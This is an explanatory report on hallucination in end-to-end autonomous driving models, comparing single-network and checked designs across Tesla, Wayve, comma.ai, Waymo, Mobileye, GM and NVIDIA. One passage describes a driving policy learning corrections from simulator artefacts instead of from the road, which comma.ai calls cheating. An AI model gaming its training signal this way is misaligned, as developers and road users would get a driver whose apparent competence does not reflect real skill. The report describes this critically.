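# Whether end-to-end learned driving models can be trusted not to hallucinate in safety-critical road situations

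## What an end-to-end driving model is, and what counts as a hallucination

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network, trained as a whole, that turns readings from a car's cameras and other sensors into a path for the car to follow. Tesla, the British company Wayve and the robotaxi operator Waymo all use such models, though they build them differently. A driving model hallucinates when it produces a confident output that the scene does not support. For example, the car may brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist, or drive on as though the lane were clear when a vehicle is standing in it. Whether people can trust these models depends on how often they hallucinate where it could hurt someone, and on whether a human or a second program can catch the error in time.

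Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a well-documented failure of this kind in San Francisco on March 23, 2023. One of its driverless cars ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph, injuring nobody. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the car's software registered both sections as the bus pulled out from its stop. Then the bus moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting where the hidden front would go and treated the rear as following it forward. The bus was actually slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise added in a blog post, *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, that its cars encountered such buses every day and that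 none had caused such a collision before, in more than a million driverless miles.

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former safety adviser at NHTSA, gave a somewhat different account in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that the software guessed the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct readings from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Cruise said the software had recognised that the bus could bend, and neither of its accounts mentioned lidar, so that detail rests on Cummings. In both versions, the car acted on a prediction of where the bus was while the real bus was directly ahead.

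Cruise does not appear to have run a single end-to-end network. Its report describes separate steps for perceiving, predicting and braking, and a later recall notice from NHTSA names a "Collision Detection Subsystem". So the problem isn't limited to end-to-end models. Cruise traced the error to prediction and had a fix on every affected car within two days, and having separate steps probably helped.

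### From a chain of modules to one network

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older design as a series of steps. Sensors collect raw data, and localisation software places the car on a detailed map. Perception software finds and classifies nearby objects and estimates their speeds. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, planning software chooses a safe and comfortable path, and a controller turns that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers can test and replace the software for each step separately.

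Some of the trouble arises when one module passes its output to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that developers may tune a perception module for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and that the planner never receives whatever the earlier modules discarded. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, observe that errors also grow as they pass through the modules. Developers cannot write a rule for every unusual event on the road.

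End-to-end training replaces the separate tuning. Developers run a recorded scene through the network, measure how far its path departs from the one they want, and work backwards to calculate how much each of the network's settings contributed to the gap. They then adjust all the settings slightly, from those that process raw pixels to those nearest the output. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the method's recent success to scale, since developers can now draw on millions of hours of driving.

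An end-to-end network can still have distinct parts. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has parts that detect objects, track them, map the road and forecast motion, but its designers trained them all toward the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes an intermediate form, which combines end-to-end error signals in training with explicit objects and road elements. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov treats "end-to-end" as the name of a training method that leaves the network's structure open.

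The meaning of "end-to-end" has shifted. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) applied the term to any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, regardless of how many stages developers use to train it. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) stresses optimising perception, decision-making and control jointly, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

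End-to-end models also differ in whether they report objects while the car is driving. Guan and colleagues explain that some developers train the network to detect objects because the extra task improves what it learns, then remove that output before release, so the car produces only a path. Others keep the object list or map available while the car drives. This makes debugging and monitoring easier, but it can slow the system down, and the extra outputs need their own calibration.

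End-to-end driving dates back to the late 1980s, when ALVINN, a small neural network built at Carnegie Mellon University, turned images of the road into steering commands. The chip maker NVIDIA revived the approach in 2016 with PilotNet, which learned from human drivers to steer a real car using its front camera. UniAD then shifted attention from copying human steering to producing a whole plan. In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), in which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The newest type, the vision-language-action model, builds on a model that already handles images and text, and often outputs a written reason along with its path. In some designs the language model produces the driving action itself, while in others it guides a faster planner.

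### Training, testing and supervision

Most end-to-end models begin with imitation learning, or copying recorded human driving. The output is usually a list of points, each marking where the car should be at a set moment in the next few seconds. The simplest training rule penalises the squared distance between those points and the ones the human driver passed through. But at a junction, one driver can safely wait while another safely goes, and this rule trains the network to output something close to the average of the two, a slow creep forward that neither driver chose. Many newer models therefore generate several candidate paths and rank them.

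A model trained on human driving logs can also compound its own errors once it is driving. The logs contain few moments in which a car drifts out of its lane, because competent drivers seldom let that happen. A model that strays slightly therefore enters situations on which it has had little training, makes a larger error, and strays further. Some developers add artificial disturbances to the logs so that the model practises recovering. Others train it in simulation to imitate a teacher program that has access to the exact position of everything in the scene. Guan and colleagues warn that such a teacher can be a poor one, since it reacts to things that a model with only cameras cannot detect.

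In reinforcement learning, the model acts, usually in simulation, and receives a score for the outcome (no collision, a proper yield, a smooth stop). Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers commonly train a model to drive competently by imitation first, then use reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations. They think this second stage could make a model safer than human drivers, but acknowledge that this depends on a well-designed reward and a faithful simulator.

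Tests are similarly divided into open-loop and closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path for a recorded scene, the tester measures its distance from the human driver's path, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the model proposed. This is cheap and repeatable, but if the model's path would have mounted the kerb in one second, the test still puts the model back in the human driver's position by the next. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it meets next, either on a real road or in a simulator such as the open-source program CARLA. Such a test can expose a failure to recover from a mistake, though simulated images and traffic may differ from real ones. Guan and colleagues conclude that open-loop distance scores alone are limited evidence of safe driving, and that the evidence for UniAD's own planning consists mainly of such scores.

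The danger of an error also depends on whether a human is supervising the car. The engineering association SAE sorts driving automation into levels. In a Level 2 (supervised) system, the human must watch the road and take over when necessary. In a Level 4 (driverless) system, no human has that duty within set limits, such as a mapped service area. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can handle a whole urban trip, but the driver remains responsible. The industry sometimes markets such products as "L2++", while NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) calls FSD (Supervised) a "partial automation system". Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, as Cruise's were. Because the levels define responsibility rather than architecture, a supervised car may run one network or a long chain of modules.

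### Four kinds of hallucination

Engineers have no agreed definition of hallucination for driving. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, use one from psychology, in which a hallucination is a perception that matches nothing in the surroundings but has the same force as a real one. Taken literally, this covers only invented things, but their six types of hallucination include missed vehicles and blind regions. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) also counts the failure to detect a real obstacle. The wider usage seems right, because the system's picture of the lane is false whether it invents an object or misses one.

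Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without signals, about half of them with an injected error. Phantom vehicles, missed vehicles and information delayed by roughly 0.3 or 0.6 seconds all raised the odds of a collision. Their scheme covers only errors in the information that perception passes to control. Two other kinds of error arise later, in predictions and in written explanations.

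**A false object** is something that the system registers but that is not on the road. The usual sign is phantom braking, which is hard braking with no real obstacle ahead. Cummings gives the example of a car that brakes for a shadow. NHTSA had received 758 phantom-braking complaints about Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y by May 2022. These complaints establish only that the cars braked, because drivers cannot tell what, if anything, the software registered.

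**A missed object** is the reverse. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examined crashes of Teslas in glare, dust and similar conditions. In every additional crash that investigators found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

**A false prediction** starts from a real object but wrongly predicts what it will do. The Cruise bus is one example. Cummings describes another from June 2022, in which a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because its software had predicted that an oncoming Prius would also turn. The Prius was going too fast to make that turn, and it hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both cars. Waymo recalled software over a similar flaw. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on towed vehicles, the system could mispredict the motion of a vehicle towed at a persistent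 angle.

**A false reason** is a written explanation that the scene does not support, and only models that produce text can give one. In the clearest example, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber tested NVIDIA's model Alpamayo v1.5 on an empty suburban route in the CARLA simulator (*VLADriveBench*, 2026). The model's written reasoning described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it did not finish the route in any of four trials. When the researchers replaced that text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. NVIDIA had trained the model on real footage, so the unfamiliar simulator images probably made these errors worse.

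A plain sensor fault, such as a dead camera or a damaged image chip, does not count as a hallucination. Nascimento and colleagues do not model such faults, but they do count errors that software may make when it processes a bad input. In their example, an insect lands on a rear camera, and the program that stitches together the surround view shows a giant fly blocking the way. The Tesla crashes in glare are borderline cases, because the light degraded the camera image and the software carried on without detecting the problem in time.

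The other is poor judgement about something the system has registered. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) lists, as one of the conditions for such a crash, that the software had assigned the pole a low damage score. The system had registered the pole but misjudged its importance. The line between the two kinds of error is not perfectly sharp, because a wrong score is arguably a false perception too.

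### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

The term "hallucination" came to driving from chatbots, and the two technologies have much in common. Nebot and Berrio Perez compare large driving models, which acquire broad competence from fleet data, with large language models, which acquire it from text. Cummings makes the same comparison as a criticism, arguing that both guess the next word or steering input from statistical patterns, without understanding. Either kind of model will generally produce some output even for an input unlike anything in its training, and a smooth path doesn't show that the output is correct, just as a fluent sentence doesn't.

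A car has much less room for correction. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", and that a vehicle has no refresh button. Waymo competes with companies that rely on a single network, so he has an interest in making this point, but it is hard to dispute.

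The comparison is weakest in how errors are recognised. A reader can check a chatbot's sentence against the world, but a path is neither true nor false. If a model that outputs only a path steers toward a stopped car, the path doesn't show whether the network failed to register the car or registered it and misjudged the gap. Written reasoning does not always help. Nguyen and colleagues took a passage of reasoning that had made another model, ORION, slow down, and shuffled its words into nonsense. The effect on the path was practically unchanged. Replacing the passage with the single word "depicts", repeated, slowed the car nearly twice as much.

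## The case for trusting one learned driver trained on enough data

Tesla, Wayve and comma.ai each give almost all of the driving to a learned model, and expect it to become safer as they train it on more and better data. This expectation draws on what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which improve with data and computing power have tended to beat systems that rely on knowledge experts built in by hand. comma.ai makes openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to many ordinary cars. Harald Schäfer, the company's head of autonomy, wrote in *Autonomy* (2024) that openpilot was already driving more than half of its users' miles, although nobody had trained it to stay between lane lines.

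### Why Tesla gave up its separate modules

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained the company's reasoning in an October 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. He said Tesla used to build separate modules because engineers could debug them more easily, but the interface between perception and planning lost information, including how uncertain the software was. He showed a clip of FSD waiting until the last of several chickens had crossed a road. In another clip, an empty Tesla encountered geese that were standing still, so it backed up and drove around them.

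The difference lies in small cues, such as how the birds move their legs. In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy asked whether a modular team would have to build a "chicken leg detector". A single network can pick up such details from the pixels and use them to steer, even if no one has named them.

Tesla also found human preferences hard to write down as rules. In one of Elluswamy's clips, FSD moves into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A rule against entering that lane would conflict with a rule against driving through puddles, and the right choice depends on how far the car can see and whether anything is coming. He calls this a "tiny trolley problem" and thinks driving is full of them. A network trained on human driving can learn the trade-off from what people did.

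The puddle argument is persuasive, but it concerns judgement more than hallucination. A model could decide whether to enter the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle exactly as a careful human would and still fail to detect an oncoming car. The interface argument is more relevant to hallucination. If the perception module outputs a car ahead with no measure of uncertainty, the planner has to treat a phantom car like a real one. Engineers can pass probabilities from one module to the next. In a June 2026 talk with the same title as February's, Elluswamy granted that this is technically possible but doubted that it works well in practice. He gave no test results to support his doubt.

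### Two billion inputs and two outputs

A single network has a hard job, and Elluswamy is frank about it. Suppose that a car has seven cameras, each recording 5 million pixels 36 times a second, and that the network needs the last 30 seconds to drive well. Cut every image into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and count each patch as one token, or unit of input. Elluswamy gave the sum in a post on X, which wallstreetcn translated in *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025):

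7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 30 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.5 billion tokens

He puts the total at about 2 billion once maps, speed readings and sound are added. That is a generous rounding, since 30 seconds of sound adds fewer than 2 million samples, but he offers the figure only as an illustration. The network has to turn all this into two numbers, the next steering command and the next acceleration.

With so much input, many wrong rules will fit the training data. Elluswamy's example is a network that learns to brake in response to shaking tree branches. That rule would cause one kind of hallucination, in which the car brakes for no reason on a windy day.

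Tesla's remedy is carefully chosen data. Elluswamy estimates that the fleet produces 500 years of driving every day. If he means continuous driving, that is about 4.4 million hours, so the fleet would encounter a once-in-a-million-hours event about four times a day. A person who drives for an hour a day would wait more than 2,700 years for it. The argument from scale is mainly that a large enough fleet regularly encounters events too rare for any one driver to learn from.

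Tesla can't store all of that driving, and most of it is uneventful, so it uses triggers to select the clips worth collecting. Some triggers are explicit conditions. Others are small networks that look for a particular thing, and Elluswamy mentions school buses and fire engines as worth finding. Tesla also compares what the driving model predicted with what happened. This is probably the most valuable method, because nobody has to think of the event beforehand.

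The research group OpenDriveLab objects to the argument from scale, arguing that dangerous situations are rare by nature and that adding routine data only dilutes them. Its researchers would rather construct near-misses synthetically. Elluswamy would accept much of this, since he also calls most driving data boring. He says the fleet's advantage is in finding unusual clips.

His best example of the result is a clip from a wet highway. The car ahead loses control, hits a barrier and bounces back toward the Tesla's lane. FSD was already braking fairly hard, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, before the other car reached the barrier. The anticipation is impressive, but a model that brakes whenever a nearby car moves oddly would look just as good in this clip and would produce phantom braking elsewhere. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often FSD brakes like this when no danger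 follows.

### Inspecting the network and replaying its failures

Because a bare path is hard to interpret, Elluswamy points out that engineers can have the same network also output the positions of vehicles, the state of traffic lights, the road edges or an explanation in words. It can also reconstruct the scene in three dimensions by Gaussian splatting, which represents objects as clouds of soft blobs that an engineer can view from any angle. According to his post, Tesla's version takes about 220 milliseconds, while the usual method can take tens of minutes. If a car parks too close to its neighbour, engineers can check whether the reconstruction had the gap wrong. Like some other developers, Tesla can detach these extra outputs after training.

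These outputs should make debugging easier, but Elluswamy goes too far when he presents them as a way to make guarantees about rare situations. He had said in 2025 that only the control actions matter in the car and the other outputs are auxiliary. A network may output a neighbouring car's position correctly and still base its steering on other information.

Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest problem, since a system can drive safely for a year and then make one serious mistake. Tesla's main tool for it is a neural simulator, trained on the same kind of recordings as the driving model. The simulator takes in video and an action and outputs the next video. Engineers connect it in a loop with the driving model, which takes in video and outputs an action, so each model's output feeds into the other. Even poor driving is useful for training the simulator, because it only has to learn what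 follows from an action. Elluswamy showed it generating all eight camera views consistently for over a minute.

With this tool, Tesla can replay an old failure with a newer model or alter an ordinary scene so that a neighbouring car suddenly cuts in. It can also train the driving model by reinforcement learning, with penalties for collisions. The replays also support the claim that a single network with enough capacity can learn from all its failures at once. Elluswamy said that in a system of separate fixes, repairing one thing tends to break another.

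One replay in the February talk began with a real drive in which FSD passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog, and the driver intervened. In the simulation, the newer model gave the pedestrian more room. The simulator also left out a stop sign. Elluswamy pointed this out himself and said it wasn't the important detail, which was reasonable for that test. But the missing sign would matter in other tests, and leaving it out is the sort of error Tesla wants to catch in the driving model.

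### How comma.ai trains a driver inside a generated world

comma.ai has described its own version of this method in more detail. The company wanted to solve the drift that comes from copying human logs. Its older simulator took a real video frame, estimated the depth of each point, and redrew the scene from a slightly different position, so that the model could practise steering back.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) lists the flaws of that simulator. Other drivers never react to the car, reflections at night come out wrong, and the developers usually had to keep the shift under 4 metres. Worse, some of the visual flaws varied with the size of the shift. The driving policy, the learned rule that turns what the car senses into what it does next, could therefore work out the right correction from the flaws instead of from the road, which comma.ai calls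 cheating.

Its replacement is a world model, a network that generates the next frames of video from recent frames and the car's actions. comma.ai trains it first, on unlabelled recordings from its users. The version described in the company's release post *openpilot 0.11* (2026) has 2 billion parameters, or adjustable settings, and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of video, nearly five years of driving. By Elluswamy's estimate, Tesla's fleet would cover that much in about 14 minutes.

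The world model also has to provide the actions the policy learns from. It learned these from human paths, so on its own it would drift too. Goff and colleagues address this with "future anchoring", which means giving the world model frames from a later moment in the recording. These frames show where the car should end up, so the model can plan a way back from a wrong position.

The driving policy, a much smaller network, never gets those future frames. It drives through the generated video while comma.ai disturbs its steering, acceleration and response times. Training then pushes its actions toward those the world model outputs.

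openpilot 0.11 was the first release in which comma.ai's driving policy learned entirely from generated video and plans. In one test, the developers started the model at different speeds on an empty simulated highway. It settled at a suitable speed more decisively than earlier versions, which had struggled because the old simulator could show only small changes in speed. The policy recovered better from disturbances with more training, and the world model's images improved with both more data and more parameters. Among users of the test version, end-to-end speed control became more popular than openpilot's ordinary adaptive cruise control.

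These results are good evidence that a policy can learn everyday control in a generated world and use it on real roads. They are much weaker evidence about hallucination, since a policy has no objects to miss on an empty highway and better images don't guarantee safer driving. comma.ai expects the cheating to stop as long as the policy is smaller than the simulator, but it supports this with a general hypothesis about learning, not a direct test. Schäfer warned in 2024 that long simulations can diverge from reality because the world model starts to build on its own generated frames. The 0.11 release also keeps a fallback for the car ahead, outside the end-to-end policy.

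### Wayve's argument from new cities and cars

Wayve relies less on fleet size. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argued in a November 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, that every trip includes something new, so no training set can cover everything. A safe model has to handle situations that were not in its training data. Deploying it in a new place is a natural way to test this.

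Wayve first drove in Tokyo, in a Nissan it hadn't used before, about four months before journalists rode in the car there. Kendall said its cars had driven in more than 500 cities that year. When the model moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of local data to come within 10% of Wayve's best performance, but it needed far less in later markets. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports a similar result for a new type of vehicle, an eightfold improvement after 100 hours of data.

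Kendall divides driving into safety, flow (how smooth the ride is) and utility (navigation, signs and local rules). He says safety and flow scores were almost the same in every country, while utility was harder to transfer. For instance, a model that learned to turn right at a red light in America has to stop doing so in Germany.

Elluswamy reports that Tesla trained its first FSD software for China without any Chinese data. He showed it backing up along a narrow mountain road until an oncoming car could pass.

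Transfer is better evidence than a collection of clips, because the developers haven't tuned the model to the new place. But when Wayve's model first drove in Tokyo, it still encountered familiar things such as pedestrians and parked vans. Short stays in hundreds of cities also reveal little about an event that occurs once in a million hours, and Kendall gave no figures for the safety scores.

Kendall is more cautious than Elluswamy about what data alone can do. Developers, he said, "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He thinks unlimited data would in principle be enough, but nobody could afford it. Wayve therefore wants an end-to-end architecture that also supports a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. But Kendall is sceptical of combining a learned driver with a rules-based one, which he thinks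 often produces a system with the main weaknesses of both.

Wayve has made only part of its alternative public. Its architecture diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Timothy Lee of Understanding AI found no details of how it works. He did find a 2024 company post about an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, which Wayve trains with simulation and can supplement with other sensors. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), adds that Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of unfolding traffic and identifies safe paths. It is unclear from either account whether the safety sub-system can overrule the main model or would make the same mistakes. Nissan, which plans to sell a van with Wayve's system, seems to have similar doubts. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but found it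 hard to see how it makes decisions.

### What should happen if the argument is right

If these companies are right, serious errors per mile should fall steadily as developers add data and enlarge their models. But the total could fall just because common mistakes, which make up most of it, are the easiest to train away. A more demanding prediction is that failures will also become rarer in kinds of situations the developers never collected data on. For example, a model that has improved on stopped trucks and school buses should also do better with an overturned trailer, even if its training data included none.

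Old failures should also stay fixed. If cars keep missing vehicles in glare through several larger versions, or if developers can reduce a failure only by collecting more examples of that exact failure, then the network is learning a long list of cases, and the argument is seriously weakened. If more data stopped bringing improvement, Kendall's version might hold up better than Elluswamy's, because Kendall already expects Wayve to need something besides data.

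Elluswamy and Kendall have not yet supplied the figures that would settle the prediction about larger and smaller models. In his three talks, Elluswamy never reported how the rate of serious errors changed as Tesla's model or training set grew. He does say that drivers using FSD are at least twice as safe as those driving manually, but that compares FSD with manual driving, not larger models with smaller ones.

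## The case for a learned driver checked by a separate safety system

Waymo, Mobileye, General Motors (GM) and NVIDIA also build large learned models, but none is willing to rely on one alone. They accept much of what Elluswamy and Kendall say about learning from data, but disagree about the errors that remain after training. If nothing outside the model can stop a car from following a bad path, the model itself must almost never produce one, and these companies doubt that training can achieve that.

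Waymo has the longest driverless record of the four, more than 200 million miles by August 2026. That month, Srikanth Thirumalai wrote in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that pure end-to-end networks "run the risk of black box failures", because engineers cannot easily find out how such a network reaches a decision. He told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates. Axios reported no test results to support this. It also noted that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the biggest head start.

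### How Waymo's car produces a path and checks it

Waymo's car runs two networks in parallel and feeds their outputs into a third. The first, a fast network called the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. Lidar measures shape and distance, cameras capture colours and the text on signs, and radar measures speed and works in rain or fog. The encoder outputs a list of objects and embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training.

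In older systems, a programmer decided what to record about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether it was signalling. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's encoder instead gives each object a learned description, as in a method that Waymo researchers published in 2024. A pedestrian's description might include the position of the head, arms and legs. If he is right, Elluswamy's joke about the chicken leg detector doesn't apply to Waymo, because nobody there has to decide in advance that legs matter.

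The slower network is a vision-language model. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then tuned it on driving data, so that it could use general knowledge in unusual situations. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the lane beside it may be physically clear, so the encoder alone would detect no obstacle, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

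Waymo had earlier built EMMA, a research model that drove using only a vision-language model. It needed too much computing power and located objects poorly. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a single model like this makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

The third network, the world decoder, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. According to a diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), the decoder receives embeddings from both of the other networks as well as the list of objects. Waymo trains all three networks together, end to end.

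A separate validation layer then checks every path the decoder proposes and blocks any that would exceed physical limits, break traffic laws or risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. But the layer also uses AI, including reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", so it is harder to prove correct than a short list of rules would be, and it may make mistakes of its own. A fallible checker can still prevent many crashes if it tends to be right when the driving model is wrong.

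Whether a separate checker can catch the driving model's mistakes depends on where the checker gets its information. Suppose the decoder proposes a path through the back of a stopped bus. If the bus is on the object list, the checker can reject the path by calculating that the two overlap, regardless of why the decoder proposed it. If the encoder missed the bus, the checker needs another source to detect it. Waymo lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the decoder's own outputs, and gives safety checking as one reason for keeping explicit objects in the model. The checker therefore seems to get at least some of its information about the road from the model it is supposed to check. That would make it a good defence against a bad plan around a known object, but possibly a much weaker one against a missed object.

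Waymo's two posts also omit how often the layer rejects a path and how many of the rejected paths would have ended in a crash. The company's overall crash record can't substitute for these figures, because its cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as a checker, and any of these might explain the record.

Explicit objects also help with testing. If engineers know what was in a recorded scene, they can check the encoder's list for anything missing instead of inferring it from the car's behaviour. Waymo keeps these outputs in the car, whereas Tesla can detach similar ones after training.

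### Mobileye's argument from bias and variance

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has made the most theoretical version of the case. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, has written several essays on the subject with the computer scientist Shai Shalev-Shwartz. In one of them, *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023), they judged end-to-end driving against three requirements.

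One argument for a separate safety system is transparency. On a residential street lined with parked cars, driving slowly is safer in case a child runs out, but driving too slowly holds everyone up. The essay argues that the public, through regulators, should have a say in that trade-off, and it is hard to see how a regulator could dictate the exact behaviour of a single network.

Controllability means that engineers can fix a repeatable mistake immediately without making the car worse at anything else. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" in this respect. Elluswamy says the opposite, that repairs to separate modules tend to break other things. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's evidence comes from chatbots, mainly reports that GPT-4 got worse as OpenAI tried to improve it, so it doesn't settle the matter for cars.

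The last requirement is performance, meaning a very long average driving time between failures of a defined kind (the mean time between failures). Mobileye's target with carmakers is 10 million hours. The essay concludes that end-to-end learning is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the three requirements.

The theory behind this came in Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, and it uses a standard result from statistics:

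total error = approximation error (bias) + generalisation error (variance)

Bias is the error that arises because a model's form is too simple to represent reality. Variance is the error that arises because the model has fitted the particular examples in its training data and does badly on new ones. Engineers can usually reduce variance by restricting what the model can learn, but this adds some bias.

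Elluswamy's example of shaking tree branches illustrates this trade-off. Suppose engineers make the software describe the scene as a list of vehicles, lanes and obstacles, and give the planner only that list. This reduces variance, because the planner receives no information about branches and so cannot learn to brake when they move. But the planner also cannot respond to anything else the list leaves out, which introduces bias. An end-to-end network avoids that particular bias but has to learn from data not to brake for moving branches. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz claim that separate parts need exponentially less data than a single network.

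They fairly concede that an end-to-end network has bias too, since it must fit on the car's computer, and that an engineered system can add a component that bypasses the object list. They cite Waymo as proof that the bias of an engineered system can be small enough for safe driving. That example has become less clear-cut since 2024, because Waymo now describes a system trained end to end. It supports combining structure with learning, but is weak evidence for hand engineering alone.

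To show why they distrust data alone, they imagine a car whose remaining failures come from 1,000 different rare situations. Each has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour of driving, so:

1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000 failures per hour

That is one failure every million hours. To reach one every 10 million hours, the developers must eliminate 900 of the 1,000 situations. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would encounter one of them about once a day. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that eliminating the 900 would take around three years, even if every fix worked and caused no new problems.

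Their estimate is too low on their own assumptions. They assume the fleet finds a new situation every day throughout, but after 500 fixes the remaining situations would turn up only every second day. With this correction, the work would take a little over six years. But the fleet in the example is small, and the task no longer sounds hopeless with a larger one. At the 4.4 million hours a day that Elluswamy's estimate implies for Tesla, it would take about 17 months.

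The bigger uncertainty, as they acknowledge, is that nobody knows how the rare situations are distributed. If the same failure rate came from a million situations, each a thousand times rarer, even Tesla's fleet would need more than 1,400 years. The calculation also assumes that each fix resolves only one situation. Tesla and Wayve expect a model to apply what it learns from one odd event to others, and if that happens often enough, the calculation no longer holds. The example therefore doesn't refute Tesla and Wayve, but it does show that their case depends heavily on generalisation and little on fleet size.

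Structure can also help a network learn more from the same data. Mobileye gives the example of an unusual farm vehicle, which a car is far more likely to pass at the side of the road than to find directly ahead. If a network learns only from the driving path, it learns almost nothing from the roadside vehicle, because the path is the same with or without it. If the network must also report every vehicle in view, each roadside sighting helps prepare it for one that blocks the lane. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that this is why Tesla, whose cars drive by camera, bought 2,000 lidars, which would supply accurate positions for training. This is a plausible guess about a competitor.

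Supporters of a separate safety system also deny that end-to-end training eliminates hand-written rules. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those clips from its training data. Someone still decides what counts as bad driving, and a mistake in that decision may be harder to find in a large set of training clips than in the car's software.

Mobileye thinks there are some things a car shouldn't have to learn. ChatGPT can pass a long multiplication to a calculator, and a car can likewise calculate how soon it will reach an obstacle. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) extends this approach to safety principles, which the company writes as formal rules. Mobileye uses "compound AI" to mean a system that combines several specialised models with such rules.

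Mobileye has also tried to keep hallucinating language models away from the controls. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a slow vision-language model that gives the planner guidance about a complicated scene but never outputs a path. A fast system, which includes the safety layer, keeps control. Shashua says the slow model handles only decisions that don't affect safety, but some decisions that need slow reasoning probably do affect it. When a police officer waves traffic past a crash, for example, interpreting the gesture takes slow reasoning, and misreading it can send the car into danger. The safety layer might still prevent a collision if it detects whatever the car is about to hit.

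Mobileye does not yet have a driverless record like Waymo's to support its design. In July 2026, Shashua said in Globes' *Only Tesla and Mobileye have both autonomous vehicles and robots* that the company was "very close to taking out the driver".

### GM's guardrails and NVIDIA's second driver

GM has adopted the same term for a similar design. In *Compound AI* (2026), Pratik Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, considers surrounding a pure end-to-end model with guardrails, meaning fixed checks on its output. Agarwal thinks this would make the model safer but would not be enough, because engineers would still struggle to find out why the model kept proposing bad paths, and the model would still need a great deal of data.

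GM therefore adds structure inside the model as well. A shared encoder processes the sensor readings, and other components turn its output into a map and a set of tracked objects that people can inspect. The path generator receives these along with the encoder's embeddings. Guardrails then apply basic physics, the limits of the drivable space and safety margins directly to the path. GM can also use the tracked objects in training to penalise paths that hit something or leave the road.

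The design has the same weakness as Waymo's. If the guardrails depend on objects from the shared encoder, they cannot respond to a vehicle that the encoder misses. Agarwal gives no test results. He presents the design as a way to handle 99% of everyday driving and leaves the rarest situations, where hallucinations are most worrying, to other research.

NVIDIA goes further by putting two stacks (complete sets of driving software) in the car. One is an end-to-end stack that runs its Alpamayo model, and the other is a classical stack with its own safety-certified perception and planning. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Matt Cragun explained the design at an industry summit in September 2026: each stack produces a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one.

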